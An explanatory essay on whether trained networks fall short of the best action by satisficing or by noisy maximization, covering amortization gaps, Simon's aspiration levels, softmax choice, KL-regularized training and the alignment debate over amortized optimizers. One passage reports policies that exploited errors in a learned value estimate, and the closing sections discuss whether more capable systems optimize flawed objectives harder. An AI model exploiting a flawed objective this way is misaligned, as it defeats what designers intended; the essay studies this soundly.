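# Whether a trained network's shortfall from the best action is satisficing or noisy maximization

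## How a trained policy falls short of the best action

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, for every situation an agent may meet. Many policies today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually until the function's outputs score well on a set of examples. A chess network, for example, takes a position and returns a move. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word.

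Trained policies often return an action that is not the best one available. To state by how much, one needs a measure of value. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is how well things go on average after an agent takes action a in situation s (the literature also calls a situation a "state"). In chess a natural unit is the chance of winning. The argmax is the option with the highest value, and the same word names the operation of finding it. A policy's shortfall in state s is the value of the best action minus the expected value of what the policy does:

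shortfall(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − sum over a of π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. Suppose a player has three moves with winning chances of 60%, 58% and 20%, and a policy plays them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Its expected winning chance is 55.6%, so the shortfall is 4.4 percentage points. The rare blunder accounts for 4.0 of those points and the more frequent second-best move for only 0.4. How often a policy misses the best action and how much it loses by missing are therefore separate quantities.

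The shortfall is also called regret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the regret of a whole policy as the expected return (total reward) of an optimal policy minus the policy's own. The survey takes the optimal policy from some chosen class of policies, so if the class is narrow, a policy can have no regret and still miss the best action in many states. The formula above avoids this problem by comparing the policy with the best action itself.

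### Searching for a move and answering at once

There are two ways to arrive at a good action. One is direct optimization, which a classical chess engine such as Stockfish does by searching. It builds a tree of possible continuations by listing the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, works backward on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best resulting score. It repeats this search for every move. With more time, it can search a deeper tree and usually finds a better move.

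The alternative is to do most of the computation beforehand. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, equivalent to roughly 8,864 days of computing on a single machine. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the results. Such a network evaluates a new position in one pass through its layers, using the same amount of calculation however hard the position is. Memorizing positions would not be enough, because almost every game soon reaches one that no earlier game contained. The largest network played at grandmaster level against people but did not match Stockfish.

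This second approach is called amortized optimization because the computation spent on optimizing during training is spread over every later use. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general form. For each context x, the problem is to find the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x), and the solution is written y*(x). A network with parameters θ learns the mapping from x to y*(x) for contexts drawn from a distribution p(x). In the "fully amortized" case, the network never evaluates f when it produces an output. Training can either use solutions that a solver has already found or score the network's own outputs with f and adjust θ to improve the score. A trained network can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In one of Amos's examples, a network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that took about 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the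 same quality.

The line between the two approaches is less clear in practice. The strongest network of Ruoss and colleagues estimates the value of one move at a time, and a short loop outside the network runs it on every legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. Only their "behavioral cloning" version maps a board directly to a probability for each move. The first design therefore uses an explicit argmax over learned values, one move deep, while the only argmax over values in the second is the one Stockfish performed when it made the training labels. Other programs combine a network with a full search. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, the network suggests which moves to explore and the search explores them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts chess programs into classical search engines, networks with search, and networks without it.

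Searching doesn't guarantee the best action either. A search has limited computation, and outside board games it usually relies on an imperfect model of the world. *LePlanner* (2026) compares a learned controller with a search planner on simulated control tasks. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the planner's success rate ranged from 34% to 90%, depending on how many blocks of actions it carried out before planning again. The learned controller's success rate stayed between 88% and 94%. An amortized policy can therefore beat a poorly configured direct optimizer.

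### The amortization gap

Still, one network that answers for every state has to compromise among them. Let J(s, output) be the score that the training objective gives to an output in state s. The amortization gap in that state is

gap(s) = J(s, best output for s) − J(s, network's output)

The best output for s is the one found by optimizing for s alone, without the network, over outputs of the same form.

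The concept comes from work on a different problem. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, studied a type of model that learns to generate data such as images. One part, the decoder, turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The other part, the encoder, takes an image and returns a probability distribution, commonly a simple bell curve in each dimension, over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. Cremer and colleagues wrote the encoder's total error as a sum:

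log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

Here log p(x) is the log of the probability that the model gives to image x, and L[q] is a lower bound on log p(x) that tightens as the encoder's distribution q improves. q\* is the best distribution of the permitted shape for that image. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because even the best bell curve may not have the right shape. The second bracket is the amortization gap.

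To measure it, they kept the decoder fixed, ignored the encoder's answer, and optimized the distribution separately for each image until it stopped improving. On handwritten digits the two gaps were about equal, with an approximation gap of 1.43 nats (the unit of log-probability) and an amortization gap of 1.34. They were 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on simplified color photographs. The amortization gap, which comes from sharing one encoder across all images, thus became the larger of the two as the images became harder. An encoder with 500 units per layer instead of 200 reduced it to 1.11 on digits and 3.09 on clothing. Those figures are for training images. A larger encoder overfitted, meaning that it adapted to peculiarities of its training examples, so part of the gain did not carry over to new images.

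Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to policies. Their networks control simulated robots by outputting the mean and spread of a bell curve over motor commands. They estimated the gap by measuring how much further optimization steps improved the network's output in 100 random states. The gaps were small relative to the objective and had a negligible effect on the finished policy's performance. They did more harm during training, when a slightly wrong output kept the policy from trying the most valuable actions. These measurements relied on a learned estimate of value, which may be biased. The objective J also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, so even an output with no amortization gap would fall somewhat short of the best action.

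### Other sources of shortfall

Missing information is the easiest cause of a shortfall to recognize. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues receive the current board and almost nothing about earlier moves. But a chess game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, so a move that wins on one occasion may draw on another. A larger network would not fix this, because the network receives the same input in both cases. Ruoss and colleagues instead added a separate check that resets the estimate for any move that would immediately trigger the rule.

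A policy can fall short because it can only output a restricted family of distributions, which is the counterpart of Cremer and colleagues' approximation gap. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle that it could pass on either side. A bell curve over steering angles has one peak, so it can cover the left or the right, but not both without also covering the collision in the middle. Marino and colleagues found states with two separate regions of good actions in a simulated four-legged robot. When they gave the ordinary policy network a distribution with several peaks, its performance deficit shrank on two other robots, but it still struggled on a third, so the narrow family was evidently only part of the problem.

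A trained policy can also fall short because it had too little data or too little training. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, distinguish three errors in any trained network. Approximation error is the loss that remains with the best function the network class can represent. Statistical error arises because the loss on a finite sample differs from the loss on the whole population. Optimization error is the extra loss on the sample when the training algorithm does not find the best fit. The expected excess loss is at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. Their "approximation error", which concerns what the network can compute, is different from Cremer and colleagues' "approximation gap", which concerns the shape of its output. All three errors can contribute to a measured amortization gap, because the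 gap measures how much worse the network's output was, whatever the cause. The chess experiments showed statistical error when networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted on only 10,000 games, an effect that disappeared with 100,000 games.

*Step-DAD* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a policy that chooses scientific experiments one after another. Training has to prepare the policy for every possible history of results, but in use the policy faces only one, which may resemble few of those it was trained on. The method therefore uses some computing time to retrain the policy while the experiment is under way.

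A network can also fall short of the best action because its training target was something else. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design toward two targets. One version, Maia-3, learns to predict the move that a person of a given rating played, and it is right 57.1% of the time. A perfect Maia-3 would blunder as often as the people it models, and more capacity would only bring it closer to matching their blunders. The other version, Leela-CF, learns from games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search, but its target is not quite the best move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of an earlier Leela network, explains that the target is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, so a move that the search explored and then dropped still receives some probability. Ruoss and colleagues took their labels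 from 50 milliseconds of Stockfish, which is strong play, but a network that copied it perfectly would also copy its mistakes.

Finally, designers sometimes add randomness on purpose. In its online games, the network of Ruoss and colleagues chose its first five moves at random, strongly favoring the best-scoring ones. This added variety and stopped opponents from winning the same game repeatedly. Any shortfall measured in those openings would reflect the programmers' decision to add randomness.

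### An example with three states

The amortization gap is easiest to see where every other source is absent. Take a policy that can only output a = w·s, where s is the state and w is its single parameter. There are three states, s = 1, 2 and 3, and the best actions are 1, 4 and 9, the squares of the states. Training picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors:

(w − 1)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 9)²

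The minimum lies at w = (1·1 + 2·4 + 3·9) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 36/14, or about 2.57.

| State s | Best action | Policy's action | Error | w that would be exact for this state alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.57 | +1.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.14 | +1.14 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.71 | −1.29 | 3 |

The whole shortfall comes from having to use the same w in all three states. The policy receives the exact state as input, the data contain no noise, and training has reached the exact optimum. The output family can also produce the best action in any one state with a suitable w, as the last column shows.

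These errors are systematic rather than random. They are identical on every run, too high in the first two states and too low in the third. Repeating the same three examples a thousand times would not change w, but changing how often each state occurs would. If state 3 came up ten times as often as each of the others, w would rise to about 2.94, which would nearly remove the error there (−0.19) but increase the other two (+1.94 and +1.87). An amortized policy is most accurate where its training put the most weight. If the policy could also use a squared term, a = w·s + v·s², training would find w = 0 and v = 1, which would remove every error.

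Real networks can represent far more than a straight line. Classical theorems reviewed by Jiao and colleagues show that even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. But the theorems do not specify how many units are enough. They also do not cover cases where the best action jumps from one option to another when the state changes slightly, because the best action is then not a continuous function of the state.

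Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, proves something close to the squared-term result for a more realistic case. The networks imitate a standard statistical method that predicts unknown values, with error bars, from n data points. They compress the data into an average of features, which discards the squares and products that the correct error bars depend on. In a simplified one-dimensional version, the resulting gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or 1/n² if the summary includes the second-order features. Young also identifies an error that more data cannot remove. The correct error bars depend only on where the data points lie, but the network's also shift with the measured values as long as the design passes both through the same summary. Whether improving an amortized system removes its error may therefore depend on the kind of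 improvement.

### What the shortfall might be, and why it matters

In the three-state example, the policy's shortfall from the best action disappears once the policy gains a squared term. Before that change, every action lies within 1.6 of the best one, so someone who saw only those actions might conclude that the policy accepts anything within that tolerance. This description fits all the data, but it wrongly predicts that the shortfall will remain after the squared term is added.

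A trained network may fall short of the best action because it has a stable standard of "good enough", which a more capable network would keep. It may instead be approximating the best action imperfectly, in which case the shortfall would shrink as capacity grows. Or it may have a bias in some direction that persists as capacity grows but doesn't reflect a standard of "good enough".

The answer matters most when the objective is flawed. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, and a policy that maximizes an imperfect objective tends to find the places where the objective is wrong. Marino and colleagues saw a small instance of this with policies that maximized a learned estimate of value, which can be too high for some actions. When they replaced the ordinary policy network with a stronger optimizer, it exploited these errors more and the overestimation grew. They had to penalize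 uncertain estimates more heavily to bring it back down. The ordinary network had given some protection against the faulty objective because it optimized less well.

A policy with a stable standard of "good enough" would offer that kind of protection because it would stop optimizing once an outcome met the standard, and a larger or better-trained version would stop at the same point. If the shortfall is instead an approximation error, the protection may shrink with each improvement to the model, and a test of today's model would be weak evidence of how hard its successor will optimize.

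## What satisficing and noisy maximization each require

Economists and psychologists had exact versions of two of these accounts long before anyone trained a large network. The standard of "good enough" comes from the theory of satisficing, and the imperfect maximizer comes from the theory of random choice. Both theories describe agents that regularly miss the best action, but they explain the misses differently and so differ on what would stop them.

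### An aspiration level and a stopping rule

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes an agent that examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the lowest value that counts as good enough. Simon proposed this agent to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, calculates the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest payoff. He saw no evidence that people carry out such computations when a choice is at all complex.

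The main example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. If $15,000 is the acceptable price, the seller's payoff is 1 for any offer of at least that much and 0 for any lower offer. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. One reply is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Another is that a two-valued payoff can be a fair approximation when extra money above some point adds little.

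In chess, too, a player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of ranking all the moves on a fine scale. In two middle-game positions that Simon analyzed this way, examining fewer than 100 lines of play was enough, although there are about 10²⁴ ways to play eight moves by each side. A player who finds a forced mate, a line that ends in checkmate whatever the opponent does, generally plays it without asking whether another move also mates.

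The word "satisficing" came a year later, in a follow-up paper about an organism with very limited abilities that manages to keep itself alive. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) treat the aspiration level and the search as the two defining elements. In their summary, the agent sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the level and searches again.

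A satisficing agent has no preference among options that meet its aspiration level. If options worth 9 and 10 both meet it, the agent takes whichever it finds first. Simon accepted that predicting which checkmating move a player will choose therefore requires a theory of the order in which players examine moves.

A satisficer also stops while better options are still available, and only its stopping rule keeps it from looking further. This separates it from the agents in a 1956 model by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which Artinger and colleagues describe. Those agents can tell options apart only when the difference is large enough. Such an agent may be indifferent between 9 and 10, and between 10 and 11, yet prefer 11 to 9. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 8 is indifferent between 9 and 100. Sharper perception would change the behavior of Luce's agent but not the satisficer's.

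Simon did not spell out the mark of satisficing that matters most for trained networks. If the level is a standard for outcomes, greater capability alone gives the agent no reason to raise it. A faster satisficer with a level of 8 finds an acceptable option sooner and still stops there.

### Looser meanings of the word

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon used the term more broadly than he had before. He said that decision makers can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic model of the world or by finding the optimum for a simplified one. His example of simplification is a firm planning production and inventories. If all the firm's costs are quadratic, the best decision rule is linear and easy to compute. That rule is optimal in the simplified world but at best satisfactory in the real one.

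By that definition, the straight-line policy in the three-state example would be a satisficer, because training found the exact optimum within a family of functions too simple for the problem. Almost every trained network would also qualify, so the definition cannot help decide whether a network's shortfall is satisficing or noisy maximization. The narrower definition, which requires a level and a stopping rule, can fit some policies and not others.

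Another loose usage calls an agent satisficing if it gets close enough to the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry notes that, if one ignores the search and fixes the level for a given problem, "ε-efficiency" methods, which accept anything within a distance ε of the best, can capture the choices that satisficing allows. In a single problem where the best option is worth 10, a level of 8 and an ε of 2 admit the same options. But if the best option in the next problem is worth 20, an agent that must get within 2 of it needs at least 18, while the satisficer still accepts 8. The ε description also fits any policy whose errors happen to be small, including the straight-line policy.

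Many authors keep the aspiration level but drop the search. In the simplest of the models that Artinger and colleagues group under this heading, outcomes at or above the level are worth one, all others are worth zero, and the agent maximizes the probability of success. In an early version, from 1968, a decision maker minimizes the chance of bankruptcy. These agents are still maximizers, but their payoff has only two values. The model is relevant to networks trained on rewards that stop rising, but it has no stopping rule, so the agent will try to raise a 98% chance of success to 99% regardless of the other consequences.

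### When the threshold comes from maximizing

Simon showed in the appendix to his 1955 paper that an agent can follow his procedure exactly and still be a maximizer if looking at options takes time, money or effort. Suppose the house seller knows how likely each offer is on each future day. The acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price then equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and acting optimally from tomorrow on. If the house is certain to sell by some final day, the seller can compute all the prices by working backward from that day.

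Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rule for a buyer who can return to earlier options. Let u be the best value seen so far, k the cost of looking at one more option, and f the distribution from which values come. Another look improves on u only if the new value x is higher, so it is worth its cost when

k ≤ ∫ from u to ∞ of (x − u) · f(x) dx

The right-hand side is the expected improvement. It falls as u rises, so the two sides are equal at only one value, u\*. The buyer should keep looking if the option in hand is worth less than u\* and stop if it is worth more. Dean shows by backward reasoning that the same u\* applies however many options remain.

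Take values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The expected improvement is then (10 − u)²/20, and u\* = 10 − √(20k). With a cost of 0.2 per look, u\* is 8, and this buyer makes the same choices as a satisficer whose level is 8. If the cost falls, the satisficer's level stays at 8, but the buyer's threshold rises to 9 at a cost of 0.05 and to 9.9 at 0.0005. When looking is free, the buyer examines everything and takes the best. More capacity often makes each option easier to evaluate, so a threshold that comes from weighing costs will tend to rise as systems improve.

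The optimal threshold should also rise one for one with the average value of the options and rise with their spread, but it should not depend on how many there are. Dean reports an experiment in which 76 participants chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each option was worth its total. Participants could change their selection at any time, and the experimenters estimated the value at which participants stopped looking. For sums with three operations, the estimated level was about 9.5 with 10 options, 11.2 with 20 and 15.5 with 40. For sums with seven operations, it was 6.4, 10.0 and 10.8. Harder sums lowered the level, as the theory predicts when each option takes more effort to evaluate. But larger sets raised it, so these people had neither the optimal threshold nor a fixed one.

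The secretary problem is a purer case of maximizing with a threshold. Candidates appear in random order, an employer can hire only the one just interviewed, and the aim is to hire the best. Artinger and colleagues recount that when the employer can see only relative ranks, the best plan is to pass over about the first 37% of candidates and then hire the first one who beats all of those. The plan has an aspiration level and a stopping rule, and both serve the goal of hiring the best candidate.

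Optimal search can produce a stopping threshold, but it doesn't always. Roy Radner points out in *Satisficing* (1975) that in some fairly simple search problems, no aspiration level describes the best policy, even if the level can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Whether an agent's behavior shows a stopping threshold is therefore weak evidence about its aim. A threshold changes with the cost of search if it comes from a cost calculation, but not if it is a standard.

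### How stable the level has to be

Simon did not think that most people calculate optimal thresholds, which would require a seller to have practically complete information about all future offers. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what comes in, and adjusts the price until someone meets it. Artinger and colleagues describe research on an online used-car market in which virtually all dealers similarly set a high initial price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set margin, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars at one dealership could have different prices because one had been on the lot longer.

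Simon's rough principle was that an agent's aspiration level rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding any. Greater capability makes satisfactory options easier to find, so by this principle it should also raise the level, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that satisficing will restrain a more capable system. Simon suggested in his Nobel lecture that, in long-run equilibrium, choice with adapting levels might be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a remark from 1957 that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". If that is the only reason, agents should satisfice less as they become more capable.

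Radner gives a model in which the aspiration level rises without limit, though nobody maximizes anything. An activity's performance tends to decline while its manager leaves it alone and to improve while the manager works on it. The manager steps in when performance has dropped a certain distance below its last high and stops once it is back at that high or above. Improvements come in uneven jumps, so performance sometimes overshoots. The new high then becomes the next aspiration level, so the level never falls. Radner proved that the level grows at least in proportion to the number of cycles if the expected rise per cycle is always at least some positive amount.

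Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, a commentary on the 1955 paper, note that a satisficing agent may instead keep its aspiration level fixed and change the set of options it considers, widening the set when results are poor and narrowing it when they are good. A more capable agent of this type would examine fewer options and settle for the same outcome.

A satisficer's level for "good enough" can change and still count as a standard. For example, a house seller may reasonably accept a lower price when the roof leaks. But the "good enough" account of a network's shortfall requires the level to stay the same when only the agent's ability changes. A trained network's level, if it has one, is learned in training, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a larger network trained on the same data would learn the same one.

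The position of the level matters as well as its stability, because a satisficer with a demanding level may have no shortfall. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown chances of reward and aim for one whose average reward exceeds a set level. If the level lies midway between the best option and the second best, only the best one passes, and satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing. If the level is higher than any option can reach, the agent keeps exploring and does not settle. The car buyer in Dean's slides instead goes back for the best car after looking at every car on the lot and finding none acceptable.

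### Choosing better options more often

The rival account has no level. In noisy maximization, an agent picks better options more often than worse ones, and its errors become rarer as they become more costly. The most common formula for this is softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / sum over b of exp(Q(b)/T)

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is its value, and T is the temperature. The odds of choosing a over b are exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/T), so they depend only on the difference in value, measured in units of T. The two actions are equally likely when the difference is zero, and the better one is about twenty times as likely when the difference is 3T. As T falls toward zero, the probability of the best action approaches one, and the choice becomes an argmax. As T grows, the probabilities of all actions approach equality.

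Luce showed in 1959 that if the odds between any two options do not depend on what else is available, then each option has a fixed weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Softmax is the case in which the weight is exp(Q(a)/T). The assumption is doubtful when some options are near-copies of each other. For example, adding a second button that does exactly what the first one does lowers the softmax probability of every other option, because the new button gets its own weight.

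Random utility models, which Giarlotta and Petralia trace to Block and Marschak in 1960, can also produce softmax choice probabilities. The agent perceives each value with some error, as Q(a) + e(a), and always picks the action with the highest perceived value, so it computes a perfect argmax over slightly wrong values. If the errors are independent and all follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale T, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax.

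The formula can describe an agent whose value estimates are noisy or one that knows the values exactly but randomizes its choice. Better estimates will reduce the noise only in the first case. Someone who sees only the choice probabilities cannot tell which kind of agent produced them.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to games. Their players choose strategies according to relative expected payoff and assume that everyone else does too. For the softmax version, which economists call "logit", McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the error goes to zero, the predicted behavior approaches some of the game's Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. But the error doesn't have to go to zero. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe the random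 elements in the original framework as "not removed in some limit", which makes the noise a lasting part of the player.

Noisy maximization has testable content only if it restricts the noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without such restrictions it can fit any behavior in any normal-form game. For example, suppose an agent correctly perceives one action as worth 10, but perceives another, worth 9, as worth 11 nine times out of ten and −9 the rest of the time. Its errors average zero, yet it chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Softmax rules this out by giving every action the same kind of noise. An agent whose errors favor a particular worse action in this way is not a noisy maximizer in the sense that matters here, because it doesn't choose better actions more often than worse ones.

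### Three actions worth 10, 9 and 2

Suppose an agent has three actions with values 10, 9 and 2. A softmax agent with temperature 1 chooses them with probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻¹ : e⁻⁸, or about 1 : 0.368 : 0.0003. A satisficer that examines the actions in random order and takes the first one worth at least 8 is equally likely to choose the 10 or the 9, and never chooses the 2.

| Agent | Chooses 10 | Chooses 9 | Chooses 2 | Shortfall |
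|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 88% | 12% | under 0.001% | 0.12 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% | 0.27 |
| Softmax, temperature 2.16 | 60% | 38% | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 1.20 |
| Satisficer, level 8 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Satisficer, level 9.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a temperature of 2.16, the softmax agent has the same shortfall as the satisficer with level 8, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the shortfall. But about a quarter of the softmax agent's shortfall comes from the rare times it picks the 2, while all of the satisficer's comes from taking the 9.

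The contrast grows when the best action's value rises and the others stay the same. If it rises from 10 to 20, the softmax agent at temperature 1 takes the 9 about twice in 100,000 choices, and its shortfall drops to 0.0002. The satisficer still takes the 9 half the time, so its shortfall rises from 0.5 to 5.5.

Adding the same amount to every action's value also distinguishes the two accounts. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, so its probabilities and shortfall don't change. The satisficer's shortfall does. With 7 added, the values are 17, 16 and 9. All three actions now pass the satisficer's level, so it chooses each a third of the time, and its shortfall is 3. With 5 subtracted, the values are 5, 4 and −3, and none passes. A satisficer that behaves like Dean's car buyer then examines all three actions and takes the 5, with no shortfall. Such a satisficer therefore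 chooses less carefully when all its options are good than when they are all bad.

A large number of poor options has the opposite effect. Adding 1,000 more actions, each worth 2, to the original three raises the shortfall under softmax at temperature 1 to about 1.8. Each added action is very unlikely to be chosen, but together they attract almost 20% of the choices. The satisficer's choices don't change, but it has to examine about 335 actions on average to find an acceptable one, up from 1.3.

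### Randomness that more capacity does not remove

Noise is a sign of limited ability if it comes from poor estimates of value, and a larger network would then have less of it. But if randomness is part of the training target, the function that training would produce with unlimited capacity and data, a larger network need not have less noise.

A common method of training language models has such a target. Developers start from a reference policy p0, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They reward good outputs and penalize the new policy p for moving away from p0. For a single situation, training seeks the p that maximizes

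sum over a of p(a) · r(a) − T · sum over a of p(a) · log(p(a)/p0(a))

where r(a) is the reward for action a. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p0. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The temperature T sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

p\*(a) = p0(a) · exp(r(a)/T) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the maximum, substitute r(a) = T · log(p\*(a)/p0(a)) + T · log Z into the objective. It becomes

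T · log Z − T · sum over a of p(a) · log(p(a)/p\*(a))

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p\*, which has its minimum, zero, when p equals p\*.

If the reference policy treats all actions alike, p\* is ordinary softmax. For actions worth 10, 9 and 2 and a temperature of 1, training would then push a network towards choosing them 73%, 27% and 0.02% of the time, and a network of unlimited size would match those frequencies exactly. Its average shortfall of 0.27 would be permanent, although it has no aspiration level and the exact rewards determine its output.

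Reference policies rarely give every action the same probability. Suppose p0 gives the three actions 10%, 80% and 10%. The optimum then chooses the 10 about 25% of the time and the 9 about 75%, for a shortfall of 0.75. This isn't noisy maximization as defined above, because the agent picks a worse action more often than the best one. It isn't satisficing either, because raising the best action's reward from 10 to 11 nearly doubles its probability, to 48%, whereas a satisficer with a level of 8 would not react. The shortfall results from a compromise between the reward and the reference policy. More capacity brings the network closer to that compromise, so if a small network happened to choose the 10 more than 25% of the time, a larger one would have a bigger shortfall.

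Lowering the temperature T in training leads to the best action, as long as p0 gives that action some chance. In this example, the 10 becomes more probable than the 9 once T is below about 0.48. A language model also has a separate sampling temperature, which users can change after training to make its outputs more or less random. Setting that to zero makes the model always choose the most probable action under p\*. With a training temperature of 1, that action is the 9, so the shortfall increases from 0.75 to 1.

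Conversely, the straight-line policy's errors involved no randomness, yet more capacity removed them. Randomness is a property of a single policy's outputs, whereas whether a shortfall disappears with capacity depends on how policies of increasing capacity compare with their training target, and on how that target compares with the best action.

### What each account predicts

Noisy maximization therefore needs two columns in a table of predictions, one for softmax noise in the training target and one for errors from limited capacity. The capacity column assumes that these errors behave like random utility noise, so errors that lose more utility are rarer. Only one factor changes in each row.

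| Change | Satisficing at a fixed level | Optimal search with a cost per look | Softmax in the training target | Argmax blurred by limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best option improves while a worse one remains acceptable | Same choices, larger shortfall | Same choices, unless the agent comes to expect better options generally | Picks the best more often | Picks the best more often |
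| Every option gains the same amount | More options pass, so the agent is less selective | Same choices, once the agent knows of the gain and raises its threshold to match | Same choices | Same choices |
| Many poor options join the set | Same choices after a longer search | Longer search, and a lower threshold if the agent knows | Picks poor options more often in total | Picks poor options more often in total |
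| Acceptable options come up in a different order | Different choice | Different choice | Same choices | Same choices |
| Capacity grows | Same level and same shortfall | Threshold rises if each look gets cheaper | Shortfall persists once the network matches its target | Shortfall shrinks toward zero |
| Search becomes free | Still stops at the first acceptable option | Examines everything and takes the best | Shortfall persists if the agent still samples from the target | Shortfall shrinks as search corrects the estimated values |

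## The argument that trained policies never compute an argmax

The last column of that table treats a trained network as a maximizer that makes mistakes. Some people who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, reject this description. A network that maps a situation to an action in one step never looks for the best action, so they see no reason to call it a maximizer at all. Written out, the argument has two premises, a conclusion, and a further step that only some people take:

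1. When a trained policy acts, it evaluates a fixed function and compares no alternatives.
2. Anything that compares no alternatives is not a maximizer.
3. So trained policies are not maximizers.
4. They settle instead for actions that are good enough.

### Who holds which step

The first premise comes mostly from Beren Millidge, who applied the distinction between direct and amortized optimization to AI safety. *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a summary of Millidge's view on the forum LessWrong, says that a direct optimizer computes which action maximizes an objective, while an amortized optimizer applies a learned function to its input and is "not directly computing" an argmax of any objective when it acts. According to the summary, the two are ends of a spectrum, and sophisticated systems will probably combine them.

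In a related argument about reinforcement learning, Alex Turner claimed in 2022 that reward is not what the trained agent optimizes. Reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded each time it puts trash in a can may develop a goal involving trash without ever representing the reward. Turner restricted the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. The claim doesn't rely on the second premise, because Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over finishing its task, whether or not it searches for reward internally.

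Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes an agent as a collection of "shards", which are influences on its decisions. Past rewards shape each shard, and certain situations activate it. One example is a baby's tendency to reach for juice when a juice bottle is in view. Most shards do no searching, but they push a planner toward some plans and away from others, and the planner can compare plans. According to shard theory, then, an agent can compare alternatives but does not maximize one fixed objective.

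The second premise is usually unstated, and the fourth step goes beyond what Millidge or Turner claimed. A commenter on the summary *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”* did raise a version of that step, asking where amortized optimization falls between a full optimizer and a quantilizer. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random among its top-ranked actions instead of always taking the first. The commenter guessed that amortized optimization would be less maximizing than ordinary reinforcement learning. The summarizer replied that amortization is "another dimension entirely". If that is right, we can't infer how close a policy comes to the best action from the fact that it is amortized.

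### Whether policies compare alternatives

Taken literally, the first premise is false of most networks that choose from a list. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero computes a score for every possible move, discards the illegal ones, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax. A language model likewise scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At a sampling temperature of zero, the program then picks the option with the highest score, and another commenter on the LessWrong summary pointed out that this is also an argmax.

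But these scores are not necessarily values. In the earlier example with a reference policy, a temperature of zero always selected the action worth 9 over the one worth 10. The argmax also covers only one word at a time. Suppose a model gives the first word A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and the most likely next word has a probability of 50% after A and 90% after B. Taking the most likely word at each step produces a phrase with a probability of 30%, but the most likely phrase starts with B and has a probability of 36%.

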